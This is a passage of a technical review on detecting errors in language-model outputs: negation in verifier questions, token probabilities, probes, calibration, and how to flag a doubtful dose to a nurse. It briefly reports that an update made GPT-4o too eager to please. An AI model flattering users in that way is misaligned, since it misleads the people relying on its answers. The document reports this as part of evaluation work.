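How a verifier words its question can matter as much as which model answers it. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) had eight AI judges check 600 generated images, some of which were supposed to leave something out. For "a non-wooden bench", the question could be "Is the bench wooden?", where the right answer is no, or "Is the bench non-wooden?", where it is yes. All eight judges agreed less with human annotators when the question contained the negation. Kappa fell from 0.74 to 0.67 for the best judge and from 0.69 to 0.50 for the worst affected. The size of the effect may differ for text.

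Text models are sensitive to wording too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 mostly open models on yes-or-no questions about what follows from statements containing words such as "probably" and "might". Asking "Is it incorrect that…" instead of "Is it not correct that…" changed accuracy by as much as 64 points, although the two mean the same. The second can sound like an invitation to agree. Many models also favoured one answer whatever the question, so the study scored each model on its accuracy where "yes" was right or where "no" was right, whichever was lower. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores 0. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance.

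That bias is a good reason to ask a verifier the opposite question as well. If it answers "yes" both to "Does the transcript say that the patient is allergic to penicillin?" and to "Does the transcript say that the patient is not allergic to penicillin?", at least one answer is probably wrong, and a person should check the transcript. Two consistent answers can still both be wrong if the verifier misread the transcript the same way each time. No published test seems to measure how many flipped negations this method catches in text.

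In the closest experiment, *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) searched for evidence using both a claim and a machine-written opposite, but did not change the question given to the verifier. Accuracy usually changed by a few points, more often up than down. One model's accuracy dropped from 43% to 23% on one set of claims, but this may be a misprint, because the same row of figures appears under another set. The opposites were also unreliable. For example, the system turned a claim that 5% of deaths around birth are due to low birth weight into one that 95% are not, which means the same thing. A developer who automates the opposite question has to check that it is the opposite.

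Offering a model "X" and "no X" as rival answers can lead it to choose the negation wrongly. Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CXR-ContraBench*, asked models which finding was present on a chest X-ray, with options such as "consolidation" (a sign of pneumonia), "no consolidation" and one other finding. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, chose the negated option in 153 of 235 cases, although the finding was present in all of them. GPT-4o, an older model, did so in 25. A simple rule that replaced "no X" with "X" whenever the question asked for a present finding raised MedGemma's accuracy from 31% to 97%. The rule works only because "no consolidation" can never be the right answer to that question, so it can't be used to correct clinical notes, where "no consolidation" is often true.

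For a note, it is probably safer to word the question positively and allow three answers: "According to the transcript, is the patient allergic to penicillin: yes, no, or not stated?" The verifier should answer from the transcript before seeing the note, and a program can then compare the answer with the note. The verifier needs the third option because a patient who was never asked about allergies is different from one who said they had none.

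## Whether a model's confidence reveals a wrong number or date

When a chatbot answers from memory, a checking program has no source text to compare the answer with. But the chatbot computes a probability for every digit it writes. If wrong digits tend to get lower probabilities than right ones, the program could use those probabilities to choose which numbers and dates to check first.

### Error rates by type of word

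Numbers had the highest error rate in HalluEntity, a collection of 157 biographies written by an older version of ChatGPT. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) used an earlier study's fact-checks of these biographies to trace each error to a particular word or phrase (*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*).

| Type of word | Share of all words | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
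| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% |
| Common nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% |
| Prepositions | 15.1% | 11.7% |

The gap in hallucination rates between numbers and nouns is small. Proper nouns accounted for more than three times as many wrong words as numbers did, because numbers are rare. Position in the sentence mattered at least as much as word type, with 9% of the first six words hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. Biographies often put dates and places at the end of a sentence, which may partly explain the high rate for numbers.

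Real conversations show a wider gap, though it was measured by topic, not by word. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) labelled 800 answers that 25 chatbots gave people in 2023. They found hallucinations in 31.4% of all answers, but in 60% of answers about mathematics and numbers, and also 60% of those about dates and calendars. They counted any error in an answer, including faulty reasoning around a correct figure. The 60% rates are rough because the 400 conversations covered 24 topics, an average of about 17 conversations per topic.

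Evidence on current models is thinner. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts an older OpenAI test down to 1,000 short factual questions. According to Epoch AI's page on the test, 22% of the answers are dates and 19% are numbers. The published scores combine all answer types, so they don't show whether a model that gets most names of people right also gets most dates right. Separate scores for each type would also need careful reading, because the graders accept a margin of error on larger numbers but not on years. For example, an answer of 8,333 passes when the true figure is 8,282.

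### Token probability and entropy

The simplest signal is the surprise of each token, −log p(token written), which uses the same formula as the training loss.

Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over all the tokens v it could have written at that point:

entropy = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, 0.69 when two tokens share it equally, and 2.30 when all ten digits are equally likely.

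The next table shows invented probabilities for a model that gives each digit its own token. The model writes "The company was founded in 1939", but the true year is 1947.

| Token written | Probability | Alternatives | Surprise | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| founded | 0.35 | established 0.30, formed 0.20, created 0.15 | 1.05 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 2 (0.01) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 8 (0.03) | 0.03 | 0.13 |
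| **3** | 0.40 | 4 (0.60) | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| **9** | 0.90 | 8 (0.10) | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The probability of the whole year is the product of its four digits' probabilities, about 0.35. Their average is about 0.8, which makes the year look reliable, because almost all the uncertainty is in the third digit. If a model wrote "193" as one token, the uncertainty would be in that token instead.

The last digit is also wrong, but the model gives it a probability of 0.90 because 1939 is a common way to continue "193". Snel and Oh (*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, 2025) found this pattern in answers from four older open models. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong item a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Entropy had an AUROC close to 0.8 on the first token of an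 error and barely above 0.5 on the tokens after it.

The word "founded" is correct, but it looks more suspicious than the wrong digit on both measures because four verbs would fit equally well and each gets a modest probability. A program that flags low probabilities will therefore flag many harmless word choices.

Yeh and colleagues tested five signals on the biographies. The table shows the results with Llama 3 8B, using the cut-off for each signal that best balanced errors found against false alarms.

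| Signal | AUROC | Errors found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 74% | 18% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 86% | 17% |
| Probability grouped by meaning | 0.57 | 100% | 15% |
| Probability weighted by importance | 0.67 | 51% | 26% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 66% | 38% |

An average biography has 120 words and phrases, of which 18 are wrong. Token probability flags about 74 of the 120 and catches 13 of the errors, while Focus flags about 31 and catches 12.

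Grouping alternatives by meaning failed in the test, where the best cut-off flagged everything. In principle, it should solve the problem with "founded". The method adds up the probabilities of all alternatives that mean the same as the chosen word, then divides by that sum plus the probabilities of alternatives that contradict it. "Founded" would then score 1, and the wrong "3" would still score 0.40. The method may have failed because it relied on a small entailment model to compare sentence fragments.

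Focus uses context in three ways. It ignores everything except keywords such as names and dates, adjusts each probability for how common the word is, and adds uncertainty from the earlier words that the model was attending to:

score of a keyword = its own uncertainty + 0.9 × uncertainty passed on from earlier words

Much of Focus's advantage comes from ignoring ordinary words, which are rarely wrong. It still flagged many correct names, including "American" in one biography. Someone who already checks only numbers and dates would therefore gain less from Focus than the rise from 0.57 to 0.78 suggests.

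For a longer text, developers often want one score that warns of an error anywhere in it. Perplexity, the usual choice, is the exponential of the average surprise, and a long correct passage can hide a short error. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and one digit has 0.10, perplexity rises only from 1.05 to 1.08. The lowest single probability exposes that digit but also flags every rare surname. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, compromise by averaging the probabilities in each run of three tokens and taking the lowest average:

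lowest span confidence = min over all positions j of (p_j + p_{j+1} + p_{j+2}) / 3

Here the score would fall from 0.95 to 0.67. In tests on older open models, the score was usually better than perplexity for identifying wrong answers to short questions.

### Asking again and comparing

Asking a model the same question several times gives another signal. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, a strong hint that it was guessing. Semantic entropy measures such disagreement. It groups the answers by meaning, so that "3 April" and "April 3" count as one, and applies the entropy formula to the share of answers in each group. Ten identical answers give 0, and a split of six to four gives 0.67.

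Comparing repeated answers can't catch an error that the model makes every time. If a model has learned a wrong dose, all ten of ten runs will give that dose. Qiao and colleagues compared their single-run score with EigenScore, which measures how much several sampled answers differ. On one set of trivia questions answered by Qwen2.5 7B, the single-run score had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for EigenScore. On questions about a supplied passage, EigenScore did better, at 0.59 compared with 0.54, but both were little better than chance.

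### Confidence stated in words

Users of a commercial chatbot often can't see token probabilities, but anyone can ask the model how sure it is. Researchers have disagreed about which signal is better, and the answer depends heavily on how they measure it.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked five small open models for short answers and the probability that each answer was correct. They then kept the answers fixed and measured the probability of the same words after different prompts.

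| Signal for the same answers | AUROC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | not affected |

Stated confidence does better than token probability in the first comparison but worse in the second. Most of the difference came from the prompt's instruction, so a developer should read the probabilities where the model wrote the answer. The result also casts some doubt on the low scores for the biographies, since the models that supplied those probabilities were reading text that ChatGPT had written.

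A model's stated confidence may also reflect its willingness to give an answer more than the answer's accuracy. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, rated their confidence, and only later chose between giving the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". For the four models that didn't reason first, which were tested on multiple-choice questions, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, against 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. Stated confidence was usually much better at predicting whether the model would give the answer. One model, Gemma 4 31B, rated its confidence at 100 for more than 98% of its answers on one test, which makes the rating useless for choosing what to check.

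A model's confidence ratings aren't arbitrary. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that Gemma 3 27B forms an estimate of its confidence immediately after its answer, before anything in the prompt asks for one. When they copied the internal state at that point from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell. The state also held information that the token probabilities did not.

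Reasoning can make a model's confidence rating more accurate. In an example from *CALIBER* (2026), a model gave 1730 as the year the Colombian municipality of San Eduardo was founded. The year was wrong, and the model's confidence fell from 0.80 before it reasoned to 0.30 afterwards. This is a single case, but a reader who saw only the first figure would have had little reason to check the year.

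Models can also express low confidence by declining to answer, and they differ widely in how often they do. Epoch AI reports that, before it began instructing models to guess, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the SimpleQA Verified questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In the earlier tests by Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 attempted about a third of the questions and got 54% of those right, while GPT-4o attempted nearly all and got 36% right. A date from a model that often declines therefore deserves a little more trust, but nearly half of Claude Opus 4's attempted answers were still wrong.

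### Whether numerical ranges contain the truth

A model can give a range for a quantity, and about 90% of its 90% confidence ranges should contain the true value. *QuantSightBench* (2026) points out that most methods for measuring a model's uncertainty were designed for separate answers such as A, B or C, and don't carry over to quantities.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small commercial models to estimate, to the nearest power of ten, quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% confidence ranges contained the true value about 65% of the time. Requesting a higher confidence level made almost no difference. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the true value in 63% of cases when 90% confidence was requested, and in 64% when 99% was requested.

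A method called conformal prediction can correct this. The developer collects questions with known answers and measures how far each true value falls outside the model's range. From those distances the developer picks a margin q large enough to cover the required share of cases, and widens every later range by it:

corrected range = [low − q, high + q]

This brought coverage close to 99%. It works for rough estimates, but a dose range wide enough to be almost certain to contain the right dose could be too wide for a nurse to use.

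Newer models did no better on a specialised task. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models to predict ranges for how well various algorithms would perform. GPT-5's ranges contained the true value 15% of the time, Gemini 3's 13% and Claude's 39%. Ranges drawn at random contained it 37% of the time. The models' ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the real uncertainty, so they were usually in the wrong place, not just too narrow. Neither study tested remembered doses or dates.

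A narrow range can also reflect consistency without accuracy. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) shows that software can use a model's internal activity to estimate how much its numerical predictions would vary over many runs. These ranges contained the model's own predictions about as often as they should, so a model that always gave the same wrong dose would get a very narrow range.

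### Probes on a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. For each token, the simplest kind multiplies the activations h by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result to a probability with the S-shaped function σ:

p(token is part of an error) = σ(w · h + b)

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on long answers in which every name, date and citation was labeled as supported or not. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label each one after searching the web for it.

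The labels often covered more words than the error did. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, but a probe trained token by token would learn to treat "born" as an error too. The researchers therefore added a penalty that depends only on the highest score in the span:

- for a wrong span, penalty = −log(highest score)
- for a correct span, penalty = −log(1 − highest score)

If the probe scores "born" and "in" at 0.05, "20" at 0.10 and "02" at 0.90 in a wrong span, the penalty is only 0.11, although three of the four scores are low. A correct span gets a small penalty only if every token in it scores low. Training began with the token-by-token penalty and gradually shifted to this span-level one, so the probe could flag a wrong year by giving only its last digits a high score.

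The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The stronger probe also trains small additions to the model's own layers.

| Method | AUROC, general facts | Errors found at a 10% false-alarm rate | AUROC, health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 |
| Stronger probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 |

The probes were not trained on the health questions, so their lead there is a good sign. In an answer with 100 names, numbers and dates, 15 of them wrong, the stronger probe would find about 11 of the errors and wrongly flag eight or nine correct items. The older signals do much better when the answer is a single fact. On trivia questions, token entropy reached 0.84 for this model and 0.94 for a smaller one.

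These scores measure agreement with Claude's labels, which were imperfect. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. A person who independently labelled 50 items agreed with the system on 84% of them.

A probe of this kind looks for invented items, so it can miss a real date attached to the wrong event. Most of the faulty claims that Zhu and colleagues found in agents' answers about company filings were errors of this sort. The probes also learned to detect conflicts with world knowledge, not with a supplied transcript or contract. When Obeso and colleagues stopped the model whenever a probe's score rose too high, reducing errors by a worthwhile amount also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

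Probing a model requires access to its activations, which most users of commercial chatbots don't have. But they can run the chatbot's text through an open model and probe that model instead. In tests on five open models, probing a model other than the one that wrote the text usually lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04.

### Detectors that read the finished text

Two detectors from 2026 also score individual tokens but don't need the writing model's activations. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mark errors in mathematical solutions, using labels from four larger models. On one test set, training raised the F1 of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 10% to 64%. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model more than fifty times its size, scored 55%.

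Making the detector larger mostly reduced false alarms. On correct solutions from the same set, the smallest detector flagged about 5% of the tokens and the largest, with 8 billion parameters, flagged about 1%. For a correct solution of 500 tokens, that means roughly 26 false flags with the smallest detector and six with the largest. GPT-5 and another OpenAI model labelled the errors, so the detectors may miss the same errors those models miss.

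*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) uses the fact that errors come in runs. In a collection of answers based on supplied documents, a word was wrong 90% of the time when the previous word was wrong, but only 0.6% of the time when the previous word was right. The detector combines clues such as whether a word appears in the source and how unlikely it is according to a small model, then considers neighbouring words together. This raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.84. It helps with the later tokens of an error, which entropy alone hardly detects.

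The F1 was still only about 24%, because wrong words made up less than 6% of the text and even a good ranking produces many mistakes when errors are that rare. The method is also probably weakest on the errors that matter most here, because a single changed digit has no wrong words around it to help detect it, and a dropped "not" leaves no token to score.

### Calibration on average and on doses

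A model can be well calibrated over a whole text but poorly calibrated on the few spans where an error could hurt someone. In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 spans and gives each one 90% confidence.

| Spans | Number | Stated confidence | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording and names | 900 | 90% | 840 | 93% |
| Doses of common drugs | 50 | 90% | 45 | 90% |
| Doses of rare drugs | 50 | 90% | 15 | 30% |
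| **All spans** | **1,000** | **90%** | **900** | **90%** |

The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size n of each group out of N answers:

calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

All 1,000 spans fall into one group, where stated confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the calibration error is zero. Yet 40 of the 100 doses are wrong. For a rare drug's dose, the stated confidence implies an error probability of 0.10, but the true figure is 0.70. Using the stated confidence in the rule for when a check is worthwhile would therefore underestimate the value of checking that dose sevenfold.

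Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because it guarantees coverage only on average. Its ranges could contain the true value 99% of the time overall but far less often for one kind of quantity.

Published tests of current models don't seem to report calibration separately for doses, deadlines or negations. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) comes closest, with separate results for four types of question, including mathematics and questions that no one could answer. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics, but working out a sum is very different from recalling a date. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model overall, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated.

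A hospital or law firm can check a sample of doses or deadlines in its own documents and compare their accuracy with the model's stated confidence. In the invented example, this would lower the confidence figure for doses from 90% to 60%. With only 100 checked doses, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 50% and 70%. The corrected figure would also be too low for common drugs and twice the true accuracy for rare ones, so the sample needs enough rare drugs to measure them separately.

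## How an assistant should signal doubt about a span

Suppose an assistant drafts the invented patient's note from a recording in which the dose is hard to hear. The dose was probably 0.5 mg but could have been 5 mg. The assistant's developers must choose how it conveys that doubt to the nurse who will give the drug. Their choice affects how carefully the nurse checks the dose and how much the nurse trusts the rest of the line.

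### Six versions of one instruction

In the table, bold stands in for colour.

| Signal | The instruction | Cost to the reader | What it implies about the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "Give 0.5 mg twice daily until 3 April. AI can make mistakes." | Checking everything, or guessing what to check | Nothing, because it covers every word equally |
| Hedge | "Give what was probably 0.5 mg twice daily until 3 April" | Working out how likely "probably" is | The frequency and date are certain |
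| Colour on the value | "Give **0.5 mg** twice daily until 3 April" | Finding the place in the recording | A check has cleared everything without colour |
| Source passage | "Give 0.5 mg twice daily until 3 April (recording: '…five milligrams, morning and night')" | A few seconds of reading | Values without a passage need no check |
| Blank with a question | "Give ____ twice daily until 3 April. What dose did the doctor order?" | A delay until someone answers | The other details were clear |
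| Refusal | "I can't state the dose. Please ask the prescriber." | A phone call, with no figure to compare | Whatever the assistant does state is safe to use |

A general disclaimer is easy to add and always true, but it applies equally to "0.5" and "give", so it can't help a nurse with two minutes to spare decide what to check. Disclaimers can still be useful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which statements about an AI's limitations reduced excessive trust.

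A hedge stays in the text when someone prints the note or pastes it into another system, whereas colour can disappear. In another experiment that Villavicencio and colleagues cite, "I'm not sure, but…" made people rely less on wrong answers, and the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but…" worked less well. Hedges suit explanations better than instructions, because a reader can't measure out a dose given as "probably 0.5 mg".

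A source passage lets the nurse judge the evidence directly, but only grounded text has one. Even with the passage, the nurse may still miss an error. The links in the basketball summaries saved readers time but didn't help them catch more wrong references.

Only leaving the dose blank or refusing to give one stops the nurse from giving a wrong dose without asking anyone. The blank would suit ambient scribes, which tend to invent details they don't have. An open question is safer than "Was it 0.5 mg or 5 mg?", which suggests the answer. Someone in a hurry may still fill the blank with the usual dose. A refusal leaves no blank to fill, but a person who can't reach the prescriber may get a dose from a less reliable source.

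Marking one value also changes how readers see the others. Suppose a long letter contains 100 values, five of which are wrong, and software colours ten of the 100.

| | Good detector | Poor detector |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 10 coloured values | 4 | 1 |
| Errors among the 90 plain values | 1 | 4 |
| Error rate of the plain values | 1.1% | 4.4% |

Without colouring, the error rate was 5%. The good detector makes the uncoloured values much safer to rely on. With the poor detector, they are nearly as unreliable as before, but a reader may assume they have been checked.

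### Colour on measurements only

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested colour only on numbers. Participants imagined running a city delivery service and chose between two large cars. The better car had more cargo space for its length, so the right answer to each choice depended on four measurements.

An initial experiment with 90 people showed why readers might need help. Users of a search tool built on GPT-3.5 took about 1.6 minutes to choose between two cars, against 3.4 minutes for people using an ordinary search engine, and were just as accurate on routine pairs. The last pair included a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong, giving the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, 47% of the tool's users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.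 Nobody who received the wrong figure asked about it again, although it was oddly small for a large car. The two groups also rated their results equally reliable.

In the second experiment, the researchers randomly divided 120 people into three groups and gave them all a tool built on the older GPT-3. One group saw plain text. Another saw a measurement in red if the model had given its main digits a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. The last group saw the red marking but not the green. Each person had three choices to make, and the model was likely to get the third wrong.

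| Display | Chose correctly when the model was likely to be wrong |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Red and green | 58% |
| Red only | 53% |

Both coloured displays did significantly better than plain text. On the two routine choices, accuracy was high in every group. Adding green to red helped little or not at all. It also carries a risk, which this experiment could hardly detect, that a wrong number in green would look as if someone had approved it.

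The improvement came from people asking again. Some participants asked the tool for the whole comparison in one query, and the answer was right in the second task and wrong in the third. In the plain-text group, 19 people did this in both tasks, and only two followed up in each. In the coloured groups, 5 of 24 followed up in the second task and 15 of 31 in the third, so the colours caused a few needless checks and many useful ones. Ratings of the tool's reliability hardly differed between the groups, which suggests that marking a few numbers in red doesn't put people off a tool.

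The test conditions strongly favoured colour. The researchers gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one in the third task, so red was a good sign of an error, and anyone who asked again got the right figure. Even with these advantages, which few real assistants offer, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose the wrong car.

### Doubt shown for an answer, a step or a word

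Villavicencio and colleagues compared three levels of detail. They asked 192 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had degrees, and none had a medical job. GPT-4o mini had written an answer to each question in advance, four right and four wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

Everyone read the same answers, but each group of 48 saw doubt in a different form:

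- no sign of doubt
- a red bar with one percentage for the whole answer, which the model had estimated itself
- a diagram of the reasoning, with the model's own percentage for the main claim and for each argument for or against it
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

Bold figures in the next table differ significantly from those for the group that saw no sign of doubt.

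| Doubt shown for | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | No clear change | No clear change | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | **31.8%** | **24.7%** | 64.6% |
| Each word | **73.0%** | No clear change | No clear change | 64.8% |

Shading words in red made people agree with the AI more. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the AI was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. Accuracy stayed the same because the gains on right answers offset the losses on wrong ones. The researchers suggest that word-level marks reassure readers locally, perhaps because most of the words have little or no red. The rise in agreement was less than six points, and the study tested about a dozen outcomes, so the rise could be due to chance. Some participants called the shading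 an "attention guide", while others called it "visual noise".

The diagram led people to check less. They seem to have treated it as a substitute for outside evidence, though its percentages came from the same model as the answer. People's confidence in their own answers fell from 4.25 to 3.96 on a five-point scale with the diagram and to 4.09 with the single percentage, but neither display improved their accuracy.

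### Why the results differ

The medical study does not show that marks on doses and dates backfire, because none of its groups saw marks limited to such spans. The shading could fall on any word, and a word often has a low probability only because several others would have fitted equally well. The yes-or-no questions also depended on the whole answer rather than on a value that a reader could look up.

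The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail. The word-level group saw token probabilities as shading, while the other two saw the model's own estimates as a bar or a diagram. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this by arguing that, in practice, each level needs its own method and display. That makes the test realistic, but a difference between groups could come from the method, the display or the level of detail.

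| | Car choices | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| What could carry a mark | Measurements only | Any word, each step, or the whole answer |
| Whether marks pointed to errors | Yes, by design | Not reliably |
| What further checking produced | The right figure | Often still a wrong answer |
| Effect on accuracy | More than doubled when the model was likely to be wrong | No reliable change |

The third row may matter as much as the first. One participant in the medical study described checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. Marking a dose as doubtful helps only if the nurse can find out whether it is correct, for instance by playing four seconds of the recording.

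The measurements in the car study were high-consequence spans because they determined which car to buy. The red-only group therefore saw marks on spans where both doubt and consequence were high. The study can't be used to tell how much each contributed, because no group saw every measurement marked in the same colour or doubtful ordinary words marked in red.

Neither experiment shows much about professionals or fatigue. The medical study excluded people with medical jobs, and the car study recruited from a pool of online workers. Participants made three choices in one and answered eight questions in the other, far too few for anyone to grow tired of the marks.

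### Whether hedging words match confidence

A model might hedge without any consistent link to its own confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this without assuming that models use words such as "probably" in the same way as people. For each sentence in an answer, they had the model answer the question again several times and measured how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence:

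confidence in a sentence = 1 − (contradicting answers / all new answers)

They then averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences containing a given hedge. If a model writes "probably" in three sentences with confidence of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the word stands for 0.8. A reader could learn the model's scale if the model used it consistently.

The 13 models were fairly consistent in how much confidence each hedge expressed within one kind of task, but less consistent across tasks. When GPT-5's average confidence for each hedge was used to predict its confidence in new sentences, the error was 0.11 on the same set of questions and 0.26 on a different set. Across all the models, the error was 0.08 to 0.16 within a set and 0.12 to 0.29 between sets. A hospital that learned what "probably" meant in a chatbot's general answers couldn't assume it meant the same in answers about doses.

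Different hedges also stood for similar levels of confidence. Most models ranked them in much the same order from task to task, but largely because "no hedge" counted as one of the options. Without that option, the rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers can probably learn more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

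Readers add variation of their own, because two people can take "likely" to mean different probabilities. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore describe each hedge by the average probability that readers would take from it and by how closely they would agree. Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that figure using questions with known answers, looks up hedges that match the corrected figure, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. The correction is

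corrected confidence = σ(w × ln(m / (1 − m)) + b)

where m is how confident the answer sounds, σ is the S-shaped function that probes also use, and the system learns w and b from the known answers. With w = 0.5 and b = 0, an answer that sounds 90% certain drops to 75%, so "almost certainly" might become "probably".

Rewriting sentences with hedges improved calibration by up to 58% in tests on five open models. However, the researchers used language models in place of human readers when they built the list of hedges, so the figure doesn't show how nurses or patients would understand the new wording. Rewriting a sentence also gives a model another chance to miscopy a dose, but a program can catch this error by comparing the values before and after.

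Better confidence estimates may not need much data. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) found that prompting older open models produced poor estimates, but training on about a thousand graded answers was enough to beat the usual methods. The study used general questions, so it is unclear whether a thousand graded examples would also be enough for doses.

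### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of assistants

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) lists calibration as part of honesty. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and be a model that "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has", which counts against excessive hedging as much as false certainty. The document also treats deliberately vague answers, given to placate someone or avoid controversy, as dishonest, and tells Claude never to assume that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. An assistant that refused to state any dose would fit poorly with this guidance.

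The constitution's calibration passage sets one standard for all claims, without singling out exact values or high stakes. Another passage, mainly about whether to help with a request, asks Claude to weigh how severe and how reversible a harm would be. Those two considerations also help to define a high-consequence span. Anthropic also recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best reply for all of them. This would be useful when an assistant can't tell why someone wants a dose. If even a few of the 1,000 would measure out a drug from the reply, the figure deserves a check. Anthropic's more detailed guidelines for its models may cover cases that the constitution doesn't.

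OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) comes closer to mentioning stakes. It says the assistant should be forthright about its knowledge and confidence, especially about "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". A dose or a legal deadline would usually qualify, though the passage doesn't mention exact values. The passage appears under the heading "Do not lie" and refers to a separate section, "Express uncertainty". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the lowest level of authority, and "Do not lie" as one level higher.

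The rules for expressing doubt are still changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that it added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026. In March, an update to one of its ChatGPT models had cut both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". Removing needless caveats is sensible, but developers who train a model to hedge less should test separately whether it still hedges on doubtful doses and deadlines.

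Published rules are also weak evidence of what a model does. OpenAI describes its spec as a target for behaviour that its models may not yet meet. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between developers' rules and their models' behaviour, including when an update made GPT-4o too eager to please.

### Marking by doubt or by consequence

An assistant that marks by doubt highlights the spans it is least sure of, so each mark is informative and a text with few doubtful spans has few marks. The car study shows how much this can help when low confidence indicates errors. But marking by doubt misses errors the model is confident about, such as a wrong dose, and the reader may trust these more because other words are marked.

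Marking by consequence avoids that problem. The assistant marks every dose, deadline and "not", however sure it is, and the mark always means "check this before you act". Software can find most of these spans without knowing how confident the model is. Hospitals do something similar when they require a second check for certain drugs, whoever prepared them. But nearly all the marks will be on correct text. If a note contains ten doses and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 90% of notes will have no wrong dose. A nurse would typically check ten notes before finding an error, and may stop checking the marks before then.

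An assistant that marks a span only when its doubt is high and an error would have serious consequences produces the fewest marks and wastes the least of readers' attention. This is the best choice if readers will tolerate only two or three marks a page. But if the rule is applied strictly, a wrong dose goes unmarked when the assistant is confident about it.

A better version lets the required level of doubt fall as the stakes rise. Suppose that checking a marked span costs the reader c, catches a share d of the errors, and prevents a loss L each time. Then a mark is worthwhile when the chance of an error, p, is high enough:

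p > c / (d × L)

The table uses invented losses (L), with c at $2 and the share of errors caught (d) at 0.9.

| Span | Loss if wrong | Mark if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | $5,000 | 0.04% |
| Date of a hotel booking | $200 | 1.1% |
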